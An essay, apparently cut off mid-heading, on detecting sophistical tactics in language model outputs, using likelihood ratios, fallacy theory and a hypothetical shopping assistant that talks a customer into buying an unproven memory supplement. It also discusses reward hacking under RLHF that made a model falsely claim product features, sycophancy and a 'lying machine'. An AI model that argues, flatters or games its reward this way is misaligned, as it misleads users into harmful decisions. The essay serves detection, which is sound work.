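# Detecting sophistical argument tactics in language model outputs

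## What makes an argument sophistical

A sophistical tactic is a move in an argument that wins agreement about as well for a false conclusion as for a true one. Philosophers have studied such tactics since Aristotle, who wrote a treatise on them in the fourth century BC. Researchers now also study them in language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word or word-fragment is and picking one. These programs now advise customers, write reports and argue cases, so people often have to decide whether to accept a conclusion based on a model's argument. The judge is whoever makes that decision, and can also be a second model, since developers often use one model to grade another's output.

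Suppose a shopping assistant that runs on a language model falsely tells a customer, Ruth, that a capsule called Veltorin restores memory in people over sixty. Ruth asks for the evidence. The assistant replies that nutrition plainly affects the brain, and surely she wouldn't deny that. She doesn't, but she asked about Veltorin. The assistant then asks whether she knows of a single study showing that Veltorin fails. She knows of none, and says she only wants to hear whether it works. The assistant answers that this depends on whether "works" means recalling names or where she left her keys, and on how large a change would count as an improvement. Ruth gives up. The assistant concludes that they agree Veltorin restores memory, and she orders a three-month supply.

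The assistant has won. Nothing it said between its opening and closing claims was false, but none of it supported the claim. If Veltorin did work, the assistant could have given the same replies, and Ruth would have given up at the same point.

### Winning when right and winning when wrong

That substitution supplies a test. Take a kind of move, hold the judge and the subject fixed, and compare how often the move wins when the conclusion is true with how often it wins when the conclusion is false:

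R = P(win | conclusion true) ÷ P(win | conclusion false)

A judge who knew R could work out how much being persuaded should change their confidence in the conclusion. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the odds that the conclusion is true after the judge is persuaded equal the odds beforehand multiplied by R, so they don't change when R is 1.

The following figures are hypothetical. Ruth initially thinks Veltorin has a 30% chance of working. Suppose that asking for a study that shows failure persuades 62 in 100 customers when a product works and 60 in 100 when it doesn't. Out of 1,000 products with the same 30% chance, the tactic would succeed for 186 of the 300 that work and 420 of the 700 that don't. Working products make up 31% of those 606 successes, so Ruth's confidence in Veltorin should barely change. Suppose the assistant instead describes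 a placebo-controlled trial that she can look up, and this persuades 60 in 100 customers when a product works but only 10 in 100 when it doesn't, because products that don't work seldom have such a trial. It would then succeed for 180 products that work and 70 that don't, and Ruth's 30% should rise to 72%.

In the psychology of reasoning, *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) proposed that an argument's strength depends on the listener's prior conviction and on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The paper used this to distinguish good from bad arguments from ignorance, which infer that a claim is true because nobody has shown otherwise. "No toxic effects were observed, so the drug is not toxic" is a decent argument if someone ran a test that would have revealed toxicity. "Nobody has proved that ghosts don't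 exist" is a poor argument for ghosts, partly because we have no test that would reliably detect one.

The same test applies to the assistant's question about studies. If nobody has ever studied Veltorin, there is certain to be no damning study whether or not the capsule works, so the ratio for that evidence is exactly 1. Suppose instead that researchers had run a large trial with a four in five chance of a damning result if the capsule didn't work, and a one in twenty chance if it did. The absence of a damning result would then have a ratio of 0.95 to 0.20, or nearly 5, and the assistant's question would be fair. The same wording can therefore pass or fail the test depending on the circumstances. Argumentation theorists reach a similar conclusion by attaching checks to each argumentation scheme, or reusable pattern of everyday inference. The two hypotheses must also be exact opposites. *When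 'neutral' evidence still has probative value*, by Fenton, Berger and colleagues, showed that a ratio of 1 can mislead when they are not. For example, "Veltorin helps" and "Veltorin harms" leave out the possibility that it does nothing.

Writers on rationality make a similar point. *Asymmetric Weapons*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who calls logic an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right, while rhetoric and violence serve any side equally well. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) imagines two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and a clever arguer who works for whichever box's owner bids more. The arguer first writes his conclusion, "box B contains the diamond", at the bottom of the page, then lists above it every sign that favours box B. Each sign may be genuine, but he would have written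 the same conclusion wherever the diamond was, so Yudkowsky argues that the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid him.

That goes slightly too far. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that convincing arguments are usually harder to construct for false claims, so constructing one provides some evidence that the claim is true. This is right about arguments in general, and it explains why R is a matter of degree. But it assumes an arguer with ordinary resources, which is a less safe assumption for a program that can quickly draft a hundred defences of Veltorin. Some moves also take the same effort whether or not the claim is true, such as asking Ruth to define "works".

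A ratio of 1 gives no reason to believe the conclusion false. Yudkowsky adds that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. Someone who dismisses every unwelcome argument as sophistry is using what LessWrong's *Fully general counterargument* describes, an argument that can discount any conclusion its user dislikes. That argument fails the test as badly as anything the assistant said.

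Hearing an argument for a claim should sometimes lower a listener's belief in it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compared two models of testimony. In one, an unreliable source's reports are unrelated to the truth, so a listener should ignore them. In the other, a source's reports can be evidence against what they claim, as when a used-car dealer's praise of one car is a reason to prefer the car next to it. A tactic could also be evidence against a claim if speakers with good evidence presented it and only those without it used the tactic. But that would be a fact about who uses the tactic, and it would need separate evidence.

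### From apparent refutation to the lying machine

Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* starts by distinguishing genuine reasoning from reasoning that only resembles it, much as tin objects can look like silver to an inexperienced eye. He defines a refutation as reasoning from what the other party has granted to the contradictory of that party's conclusion. It must contradict the same thing, in the same respect and relation and at the same time. An argument that fails any of these conditions is only an apparent refutation. For example, a speaker can seem to show that two is both double and not double, because it is double of one and not double of three. Aristotle thought that every fallacy on his list (six kinds that depend on language and seven that do not) could be analysed as a breach of this definition. He also observed that experts often lose such exchanges to non-experts because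 they fail to draw the necessary distinction in time.

Ruth's defeat fits the pattern. She doubted that Veltorin restores memory. The assistant got her to agree that nutrition affects the brain, then proceeded as if it had answered her doubt. The substitution worked under the pressure of conversation because the two claims share a topic.

*Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (Clark and Bringsjord, 2024) defines sophistry as reasoning that is both persuasive and logically invalid, meaning that its conclusion does not follow from its premises. The paper illustrates this with the lying machine, a program Clark presented in 2010. The program keeps separate records of what is true and what its audience believes. Given any proposition to promote, it uses a psychological theory of the mistakes people make to search for the argument whose steps its audience will find easiest to follow.

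People make one such mistake when told that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true: if there is a king, there is an ace; if there is no king, there is an ace. The hand cannot contain an ace, but nearly everyone concludes that it does. One of the statements must be false, and an if-then statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. Both statements have the same second half, "there is an ace", so that half must be false.

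Clark tested arguments built on illusions like this. Logic and the psychological theory predicted the same answer on half of his problems and different answers on the other half. People working alone were 22 percentage points less accurate on the problems where the answers differed. The gap was 68 points among people who read the machine's arguments, which were valid where the answers matched and sophistical where they differed. In a further experiment, participants saw a valid argument for the right answer beside the machine's sophism, but the gap was still 55 points and they remained confident throughout.

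The experiments are good evidence that invalid reasoning can beat valid reasoning in front of a human judge. But logical invalidity doesn't work well as a definition of sophistry in everyday argument. No clinical trial strictly entails that a drug will work, so the definition would count reporting one as sophistry, which nobody thinks it is. The definition also excludes circular arguments, which are valid because their conclusion is among their premises, and demands for definitions, which can't be invalid because they aren't arguments. The ratio of wins handles all three cases.

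### Lies, hallucinations, flattery and bullshit

Several other faults in model output are easy to confuse with sophistical tactics, and each calls for a different check. One is lying. Philosophers have no agreed definition of it, but *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that on the most common one, a liar states something they believe to be false. The assistant would have come as close to lying as a program can if it had held a trial report showing no effect and told Ruth that the trial was a success. Anyone with the report could have exposed that statement, but the replies that defeated Ruth contain nothing of the kind.

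A hallucination is a false statement that nobody intended, which the model produces as fluently as a true one. If the assistant had cited a nonexistent 2019 paper, Ruth could have searched for it and failed to find it, but the invented exchange contains nothing she can look up.

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. If Ruth had said that she already took Veltorin and felt sharper, a sycophantic assistant would have congratulated her. If she had called it a swindle, the assistant would have agreed. A sycophantic assistant changes its conclusion to suit the listener, whereas in the running example the conclusion stays fixed and the argument changes the listener's mind. Sycophancy and sophistry can occur together when a user puts pressure on a model. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a study of models whose users dispute their answers, found that rebuttals with more reasoning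 persuaded models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct.

The concept closest to sophistry is bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to its truth. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this indifference in language models. Its Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation, across many statements, between the probability a model internally assigns to a statement and whether the model then asserts it. An honest model has r near +1 and a systematic liar has r near −1, so both score close to 0. A model whose assertions are unrelated to its internal estimates scores close to 1.

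The index concerns the speaker's relation to the truth, whereas R concerns a move's effect on a judge, and the two can come apart. "Veltorin is where science meets wonder" is bullshit, but it contains no argument and may persuade nobody. A salesman who sincerely believes in Veltorin, and who answers every doubt by asking for a study that disproves it, is using a sophistical tactic without being indifferent to anything. (Liang and colleagues count hallucination and sycophancy as forms of bullshit. For detection it is handier to keep them apart, because looking up a citation will expose an invented paper and will do nothing about a demand for definitions.)

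### Whether intent matters

Clark and Bringsjord's fuller account does require intent. Their sophist knows that the argument is unsound, or quite possibly unsound, and has beliefs about what the audience thinks now and will think afterwards. They deny that language models are sophists in this sense, on the grounds that models predict the next piece of text and have no beliefs or intentions. In Frankfurt's vocabulary, this makes the models "artificial bullshitters", which can only be instruments of sophistry.

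They consider the objection that nobody has said what representing a belief requires, and that a strict enough standard might disqualify humans too. They answer that a person who hears that all zeepers are meepers, and that Ellie is a zeeper, has those propositions in mind before saying anything, while a neural network holds only numbers. This answer seems weak, because it establishes that people have beliefs before they speak but not that numbers can't encode a belief. Liang and colleagues instead treat a model's internal probabilities as its effective belief, and the outcomes it prioritises as its effective intent.

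*Position* (2025) raises a narrower doubt about base models, which developers have trained only to continue text plausibly. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore", such a model will supply "Ann had lunch". This does not follow, but the model produces it by the same internal process that yields valid conclusions elsewhere. The paper argues that calling this a fallacy presupposes that the model was aiming at validity. That is a fair point about base models, but the assistants that the public uses have had further training, which does have a target.

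The dispute matters for assigning blame, and probably for predicting what a system will do next. But it doesn't affect what Ruth should believe, because R has no term for what the speaker knew. A true believer could have typed the same replies as a swindler, and a detector that receives only text is no better able than Ruth to tell them apart. It doesn't need to, since its task is to assess whether the words give the conclusion any support.

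A model also doesn't need to intend a tactic to acquire it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences as a score, and training then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy for quality and is sometimes wrong. Gaining reward by exploiting such errors is called reward hacking, or judge hacking when the errors are a judge's. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer assured replies like the ones that silenced Ruth, training will make those replies more common without anyone having asked for sophistry.

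Liang and colleagues report figures that give a ratio of this kind. In a simulated shop, they controlled the information an assistant had about the cheapest product and recorded whether its replies claimed the product had the feature the customer wanted. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b, a small open model from 2024, claimed the feature in 87.5% of the cases where it was present and 11.8% of those where it was absent, a ratio of about 7.4. After RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%, a ratio of about 1.4. These claims are bare assertions rather than argumentative tactics, but the ratio is calculated the same way. A customer who was initially 50% confident that the product had the feature should have become 88% confident after such a claim from the model before RLHF, but only 59% confident after one from the model trained with RLHF.

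## How argumentation theory separates fallacies from fair moves

Liang and colleagues could calculate their ratios because they controlled the facts about each product, but Ruth has only one conversation and doesn't know the facts. Argumentation theorists, who study how people support and challenge claims, try to work out what someone in her position should look for. Their central notion is the fallacy, an argument or dialogue move that gives its conclusion less support than it appears to. The main accounts differ over what that support consists of, and therefore over how to tell when it is missing.

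Suppose Ruth also takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The assistant tells her that Veltorin makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin, because Dr Mensah says so. Mensah is a clinical pharmacologist who measured clotting in patients taking both products, and she has no financial stake in either. Now suppose the assistant had instead cited Dr Rowe, a television health presenter who has a doctorate in history and sells a rival capsule. The two arguments have the same form and conclusion, but only the one that cites Mensah gives Ruth much reason to worry.

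### The textbook list and Hamblin's attack

Most people who have studied fallacies learned a list of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* takes its core list from Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, whose 1961 edition explains eighteen informal fallacies. Copi separated these from formal fallacies, which have an invalid logical form that resembles a valid one ("all dogs are mammals, all cats are mammals, so all dogs are cats"). He divided the informal ones into thirteen fallacies of relevance, such as personal attacks and appeals to pity, and five of ambiguity, such as equivocation, which uses one word in two senses. Many textbooks add fallacies of presumption, which take for granted something that needs support. One example is the false dilemma, which leaves out some of the available options.

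The list includes bad appeals to experts, or *ad verecundiam*. People commit this fallacy when they accept a claim on the word of someone who is not an authority, or not a relevant one. This definition correctly covers Rowe and excludes Mensah. It is less help in deciding whether a retired cardiologist who prescribed warfarin for thirty years but never studied supplements is a relevant authority.

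In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin called the standard textbook chapter on fallacies "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined". He complained that textbooks repeated a tradition without understanding its history or connecting it to modern logic. He thought nearly all of them defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't, though the historian of logic Hans Hansen later showed that this definition was less common than Hamblin supposed. Like Clark and Bringsjord's definition of sophistry, it wrongly includes good but uncertain arguments, such as the appeal to Mensah, and misses circular ones.

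Even a formal fallacy is harder to prove than the textbooks suggest. Gerald Massey pointed out in 1981 that valid arguments have invalid forms too. "Rex is a brown dog, so Rex is a dog" is valid, but a logician who looks only at whole sentences will see the invalid form "p, so q". Finding an invalid form therefore doesn't prove the argument invalid, because a closer analysis might find a valid one.

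Johnson (2011), in *The Coherence of Hamblin's Fallacies*, credits Hamblin's critique with helping to revive research on fallacies. The critique had less effect on teaching. In 2023, David Hitchcock examined six of the most widely used textbooks, each in at least its tenth edition, and found that their treatment of fallacies had barely improved.

### A running record of commitments

Hamblin proposed studying dialogues instead of isolated arguments. He designed simple games in which two speakers take turns, with rules for which replies each move allows. Each speaker has a commitment store, a record of what that speaker has asserted and not withdrawn. In one of his games, asserting a statement adds it to the speaker's store, and also to the listener's unless the listener objects or asks why. A speaker asked "why?" must deny the statement, withdraw it or give reasons for it. A speaker whose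 store contains a contradiction can be told to give up one side of it.

Commitments are public, and a speaker can have them without believing them. This makes a commitment store convenient for studying language models, because anyone can fill it in from a transcript without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

Such a record shows the assistant's mistake in Ruth's first conversation. She asked for evidence, so the claim that Veltorin restores memory stayed out of her commitment store until she accepted a reason for it. In Hamblin's game, a reason consists of a statement and a conditional that links it to the disputed claim. Ruth accepted the statement that nutrition affects the brain, but she never accepted the conditional that if nutrition affects the brain, Veltorin restores memory. When the assistant concluded that they agreed, it attributed to her a commitment she didn't have.

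The games also explain what is wrong with a circular argument. Hamblin considered a rule that reasons must come from statements both speakers already accept. A speaker who repeats the disputed claim as a reason for itself breaks that rule.

The rules of the game let Ruth challenge the expert argument. She can ask why she should believe the claim about bleeding and, when told that Rowe said it, ask why Rowe's word should settle anything. The assistant must then defend Rowe or withdraw, but the rules don't specify what counts as a good defence.

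### Schemes and critical questions

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote more about fallacies than anyone else, tried to fill that gap. He collected argumentation schemes and attached to each a set of critical questions, which an argument must survive to count as a good instance of its scheme. A short form of his scheme for expert opinion runs:

- E is an expert in field S.
- E says, on the strength of that expertise, that p.
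- So, presumably, p.

Walton's fuller treatment has six critical questions. The answers for the two doctors come out as follows.

| Critical question | Dr Mensah | Dr Rowe |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | Clinical pharmacologist | Historian with a television programme |
| Is the claim in the source's field? | Yes | No |
| What exactly did the source say? | Bleeding risk rises when patients take both | The same |
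| Is the source personally trustworthy? | No known conflict of interest | Sells a rival capsule |
| Do other experts agree? | Other pharmacologists accept her result | The assistant cites none |
| What evidence is the statement based on? | Clotting measurements in patients | He mentions none |

Satisfactory answers create a presumption in favour of the conclusion, which later information can overturn. If nobody can answer a question, the argument is weak. A clear "no" on expertise or field cancels the presumption, and Rowe fails on both. For Walton, this still doesn't make the argument a fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as also requiring that the argument have a semblance of correctness and seriously obstruct the goal of the dialogue. If Ruth laughs at the mention of Rowe and asks for a pharmacist, the assistant has argued badly but done little harm.

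Walton recognised several kinds of dialogue, including persuasion, inquiry and negotiation, and their different goals affect which moves are fair. For example, a union's threat to strike is an ordinary move in a wage negotiation, but it gives no reason to believe that the company's accounts are wrong.

An analyst has to decide which scheme an argument belongs to before asking any of the questions, and the method gives little guidance on how to decide. Hinton and Wagemans (2025), in *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory*, observe that the standard catalogue of schemes lists eleven subtypes for the appeal to popular opinion alone and gives no procedure for choosing among them. Rowe is on television, so an analyst could treat the argument as an appeal to his popularity. Hinton and Wagemans worry that analysts will pick whichever scheme fits the fault they already suspect.

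### Rules for settling a disagreement

In the 1970s and 1980s, Walton and John Woods matched different fallacies with different logics. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst objected that nobody should have to learn a new logic for each fallacy, as *Informal Logic and Pragma-Dialectics* (2006) recounts. Their alternative, pragma-dialectics, starts from the purpose of arguing. Two people hold a "critical discussion" when they try to settle a disagreement on its merits. They identify what they disagree about, agree on starting points and rules, exchange arguments and doubts, and decide who has made the better case. Ten rules govern the process, and breaking any of them is a fallacy.

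Three of those rules bear directly on the tactics that defeated Ruth:

- **Burden of proof.** Anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it when asked. If Ruth asks why she should trust Rowe and the assistant tells her to prove him wrong, it breaks this rule.
- **Standpoint.** An attack on a standpoint must concern the one that the other party actually advanced. Ruth doubts that a historian knows about blood clotting. If the assistant replies that it would be foolish to distrust all doctors, it is attacking a view she never expressed.
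- **Usage.** Speakers must not be unclear or confusingly ambiguous, and they must interpret each other's words as carefully and accurately as they can. Calling Rowe "a leading doctor" breaks this rule, because Ruth will think of medicine.

The offending replies need not contain a bad inference, because a fallacy in this theory need not be an argument. A demand, a misdescription or a vague phrase is enough. A fallacy also doesn't need to fool anyone. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst dropped the traditional requirement that a fallacy must look like a good argument, since whether it does varies from one listener to another.

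Walton's account is more lenient about some of these moves. Hinton and Wagemans give the example of evading the burden of proof, which pragma-dialectics always counts as a fallacy. Walton would condemn it in a scientific discussion but might accept it in some legal settings, where the exchange has a different purpose.

The assistant's original argument from Rowe breaks another of the ten rules, which requires speakers to use an appropriate scheme and apply it correctly. But Ruth would need something like Walton's questions to find out whether the assistant applied it correctly. The rules also don't measure the strength of evidence, so two speakers can follow every rule while one offers much stronger evidence than the other.

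### Strength as a matter of degree

The Bayesian account is meant to measure an argument's strength. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) treats the traditional fallacies as forms of argument whose strength varies with their content. On this view, the appeals to Mensah and Rowe differ in strength because their warnings relate differently to the facts.

The figures here are hypothetical. Before hearing from either doctor, Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that Veltorin makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. If it does, there is an 80% chance that Mensah's measurements would have led her to say so. If it doesn't, there is a 4% chance that she would have said so by mistake. Her warning is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so Ruth multiplies her odds by 20 and gets 5 to 1, or 83%.

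Rowe warns people about most of his competitors' products. The chance that he would issue this warning is 60% if it is true and 50% if it is false, a ratio of 1.2. Multiplying Ruth's prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives odds of 1.2 to 4, or a probability of about 23%.

The answers to Walton's critical questions change these probabilities, and therefore the result. Suppose Ruth can't confirm that Mensah is a pharmacologist, and thinks there is a 30% chance that Mensah is a crank who would issue the warning half the time whether or not it was true. The probability of the warning is then 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71 if the claim is true, and 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.178 if it is false. The ratio falls from 20 to about 4, so Ruth ends up 50% confident in the claim instead of 83%. Walton would call the argument weak because one of its questions has no clear answer. The calculation measures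 how much this weakens the argument, and suggests that it would be worth calling Mensah's hospital.

The question about other experts works the same way. If Mensah's credentials check out and a second laboratory, as accurate as hers and independent of it, reports the same finding, Ruth should go from 83% to 99%. If a colleague merely repeats what Mensah told him, she should stay at 83%.

These results are only as good as the probabilities Ruth starts with, and she has nowhere to look them up. Hahn and Oaksford treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief, so Ruth and her pharmacist could start with different ones, calculate correctly and still disagree about how strong the argument is. That seems acceptable for a theory of what each of them should conclude, but it is awkward for anyone who wants a single verdict on a piece of text. The critical questions help Ruth work out which facts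 to look for before she guesses at a probability.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hahn and Oaksford regard a fallacy as an argument with a low probability on the Bayesian model. If that means the final probability of the conclusion, it can mislead. Someone who was already 90% sure that Veltorin was dangerous would be 92% sure after hearing from Rowe, but almost none of that confidence would come from his argument. The ratio of 1.2 better describes the argument's strength because it doesn't depend on what the listener believed beforehand.

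### What each account can see

These theories classify the appeal to Rowe differently. Copi treats it as a fallacy of relevance. *Logical Self-Defense*, a 1977 textbook by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, requires premises to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient, and classifies bad appeals to authority as "hasty conclusion", a failure of sufficiency. The appeal to Rowe belongs to Walton's large class of paralogisms, arguments that fail a requirement of their scheme. Pragma-dialectics sorts fallacies by the rule they break. The Bayesian account places arguments on a scale rather than in classes.

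If a non-specialist's word were strictly irrelevant, its ratio would be 1 and Ruth could ignore it. But the retired cardiologist's opinion is probably worth something, perhaps a ratio of 3 or 4, so someone who had learned to classify it as irrelevant rather than insufficient would ignore useful evidence.

Textbooks also classify other fallacies differently. Copi listed begging the question (arguing in a circle) under relevance, while others put it under presumption. The names have also changed meaning. When John Locke described the *ad verecundiam* in 1690, he seems to have meant people being too modest to contradict someone of high standing, not trusting the wrong expert. Hinton and Wagemans add that some writers use a fallacy's name only for bad arguments and others for every argument of that shape. Two people labelling examples for a computer program could therefore both mark Rowe as an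 "appeal to authority" and disagree about Mensah without either being wrong.

The accounts differ most over moves that exist only across several turns. A speaker can assert a bold claim, defend a modest one when challenged and then return to the bold one (a motte and bailey) without making a bad inference at any single turn. The textbook list of fallacies helps little here because it covers arguments one at a time. A Bayesian could treat the whole conversation as evidence, but would first have to notice that the claim had changed. Hamblin's commitment stores record the change directly. In pragma-dialectics, the same manoeuvre can be described as a failure to defend the original standpoint. Walton classes unfair ways of getting the better of a partner in dialogue as sophisms, or sophistical tactics. He calls a move sophistical because it violates what a partner can reasonably expect, regardless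 of how often it wins.

The dialogue theories are the most useful for assessing the assistant's first conversation with Ruth, while the critical questions and the Bayesian calculation are for the appeal to Rowe.

### Do the labels fit real arguments?

Some philosophers doubt that fallacy labels can separate bad arguments from fair ones. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, pose a dilemma that they call the Fallacy Fork. If we define a bad appeal to authority strictly, as "an authority says it, therefore it must be true", the argument is certainly bad, but hardly anyone makes it. If we loosen the definition to "an authority says it, which is some reason to believe it", it covers arguments that people make constantly. But fair appeals to authority also have this form, and whether a particular appeal is any good depends on facts that the definition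 leaves out.

They apply the Fork to several traditional fallacies, including *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, which infers a cause from a sequence of events. A man with a cold takes a homeopathic pill and feels better three days later, so he credits the pill. Another man eats a mushroom, feels sick within hours, and blames the mushroom. The second inference is reasonable because mushrooms can contain toxins that cause nausea. The first overlooks the fact that colds go away by themselves and that the pill has no plausible way of working. Both arguments have the same form, so telling them apart requires background knowledge.

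Personal attacks are harder to classify, because Ruth has good reason to make one. She should hold it against Rowe that he sells a rival capsule, and checking for such an interest is part of answering one of Walton's critical questions. In a textbook exercise, the same remark could easily be labeled "circumstantial *ad hominem*", the fallacy of dismissing a view because of its holder's interests. Boudry and colleagues argue that such suspicion is often reasonable, as when a drug company pays a medical researcher.

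Boudry's doubts began in the classroom, when he asked students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist (except in textbooks)* (2026), he recalls that the students reported fallacies everywhere, but most of their examples did not hold up on closer inspection. When he tried the exercise himself, he found almost none. In *Playing Fallacy "Gotcha!"* (2018), he reports that after he presented the Fork to a wider audience, readers wrote in to accuse him of a straw man, false alternatives, incomplete evidence and a false continuum in a single article.

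In *The Fallacy Guide*, Ariel replies that plain fallacies are common. Undergraduates at Tel Aviv University collected examples from opinion pieces, social media and private messages, and discussed them with each other and their teachers. Their *post hoc* examples include the theory that 5G networks caused the COVID-19 pandemic because the rollout came shortly before the pandemic, and a popular tip that keeping an avocado's stone in water stops the fruit from browning. Ariel also asks what data Boudry and colleagues have for their claim that most people are aware of coincidence.

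The collection shows that such arguments exist outside textbooks, but it can't show how common they are, because the students were looking for them. Some examples also fit the fallacy less neatly than they seem to. Believers in the 5G theory usually supply a mechanism, that radiation weakens the immune system, so they aren't arguing only that one thing followed another. The mechanism is false, but it takes some biology to know that.

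Hinton and Wagemans blame the Fork on the habit of using one name both to describe an argument and to condemn it. They would first identify the argument's type in neutral terms, then evaluate it against criteria suited to that type. This removes the confusion, since "appeal to expert opinion" would cover both Mensah and Rowe without yet condemning either. It also concedes much of what Boudry and colleagues wanted, because an argument's type no longer determines whether it is fallacious. The NESS (2017), a skeptics' site, likewise accepted that the Fork exists but denied that it makes fallacy labels useless in practice. Gascón, by contrast, wants argumentation theory to abandon the concept of fallacy altogether.

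Boudry and colleagues think the Fork also applies to pragma-dialectics. Real disputes seldom meet the conditions of a critical discussion. Candidates in a televised presidential debate are trying to win votes, and nobody expects them to resolve their differences, so judging them by the ten rules would condemn behaviour that makes sense for their purpose.

The point has less force against a shopping assistant, because Ruth asked whether a product works and the assistant is supposed to be helping her find out. Evidence that the assistant broke the rules is also easier to get. Judging whether Rowe is a good source requires finding out about Rowe, but anyone can tell from the conversation alone whether the assistant defended its claim when Ruth asked it to. Asking her for a contrary study could be fair, for instance if she had said that such studies exist, but that would be in the transcript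 too. Labels for dialogue moves therefore hold up better against the Fork than labels for patterns of inference.

For the inference patterns, the Fork seems mostly right. A program that flags every appeal to authority will flag Mensah, and one that flags only the crudest appeals will miss Rowe. Some benchmarks therefore pair a fallacy with a sound argument built on the same scheme. Boudry and colleagues suggest a more modest use for fallacy theory, which is to treat a suspected fallacy as a reason to ask for the missing part of the argument. Someone who suspects an unfair personal attack would ask how the personal detail bears on the claim and judge the answer. In Ruth's case, a warning that the assistant has given no evidence of Rowe's medical training would tell her much more than the label "appeal to authority".

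Boudry and colleagues say the Bayesian account escapes the Fork because it doesn't need the word "fallacy". They cite experiments by Hahn and Oaksford in which people distinguished strong from weak arguments of the same form, roughly as the theory recommends. The results are encouraging about human judgement, but the experiments tested single arguments, not conversations like Ruth's.

### Bad arguments for true conclusions

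Suppose the assistant cites Rowe, and Ruth works out that he is a historian with something to sell. If she concludes that Veltorin must be safe to take with warfarin, she makes the mistake called the argument from fallacy, which is to infer that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is bad. Mensah's measurements still exist, whether or not the assistant mentioned them, and Ruth may bleed if she takes the two drugs together.

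Ruth's mistake is formal. A good argument for a claim gives her reason to believe it, but it doesn't follow that a claim is false if the argument for it is bad. Discovering that Rowe is unreliable removes the support he seemed to provide. In the earlier calculation, his warning raised her estimate from 20% to 23%, so she should return to roughly 20%, not drop to zero.

Suppose a fallacy detector made Ruth's mistake with 1,000 supplements, 200 of which interact dangerously with warfarin. By the same figures, Rowe would warn against 120 of the dangerous supplements and 400 of the 800 harmless ones. The detector could correctly mark all 520 warnings as badly supported. But if it also marked them as false, it would imply that 120 dangerous supplements were safe.

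## Motte-and-bailey, equivocation and shifting definitions

Ruth could investigate Dr Rowe's warning because it stayed the same. Other arguments are harder to investigate because the speaker changes the claim, or the meaning of a word in it, partway through. Philosophers have described several such moves. They differ in what changes and when, although people often use their names interchangeably. Each also closely resembles a fair way of arguing.

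### Five moves that are easy to confuse

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within a single argument. Suppose Veltorin failed a clinical trial, but the assistant tells Ruth that doctors trust clinically tested products and that Veltorin is clinically tested, so doctors must trust Veltorin. Ruth can expose the trick by using one meaning of "tested" throughout. If it means "passed a trial", the statement about Veltorin is false, and if it means "went through a trial", the statement about doctors is false.

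Researchers who build collections of labelled fallacies define equivocation more loosely. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (2024) reproduces the definitions from two such collections, LOGIC and MAFALDA. Both definitions cover language that is merely ambiguous. LOGIC's also mentions an attempt to confuse, which an annotator can't observe, while MAFALDA's mentions only the resulting confusion.

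In a motte-and-bailey, the speaker makes a bold claim (the bailey), switches to an easily defended one (the motte) when challenged, and later returns to the bold claim. The two claims needn't share an ambiguous word, or any word.

The "no true Scotsman" move protects a generalisation from a counterexample by redefining one of its terms. The philosopher Antony Flew, who named it, imagined someone claiming that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When shown a Scotsman who does, the speaker answers that no *true* Scotsman would. Nothing can now refute the generalisation, because taking sugar is enough to disqualify anyone. Ruth might meet this move if she mentions that her neighbour Tom took Veltorin for a year and still forgets his grandchildren's names. The assistant could reply that everyone who takes it properly improves, so Tom can't have taken it properly. If its only reason for saying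 so is that Tom didn't improve, "properly" just means "successfully". The reply would be fair if the instructions on the packet had always been to take the capsule with food and Tom had taken it on an empty stomach, because Ruth could check this without knowing how his memory turned out.

Definitional retreat is any change in the meaning of a word that a speaker makes to escape an objection, so "no true Scotsman" is one example. Madsen Pirie includes it in *How to Win Every Argument*, a handbook of fallacies. If Ruth objects that no trial has shown Veltorin restoring anyone's memory, the assistant can say that by "restores" it meant "nourishes". Speakers often reach the motte this way. A speaker who stays there has lost the argument without admitting it, but has not used a motte-and-bailey unless they later return to the original claim.

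In 1938, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described persuasive definitions, which give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. In one of his examples, people admired "culture", which they took to mean wide reading and a knowledge of the arts. A speaker who cared more about imagination could redirect that admiration by telling them that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. The assistant could use this tactic before anyone objects, by opening with the remark that real medicine is whatever gives people back their confidence. Veltorin would then gain the respect that medicine earned by curing diseases. By contrast, when astronomers openly redefined "planet" in 2006 to exclude Pluto, they announced the change and published the criteria, so anyone who disagreed knew what to argue with.

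### Shackel's castle

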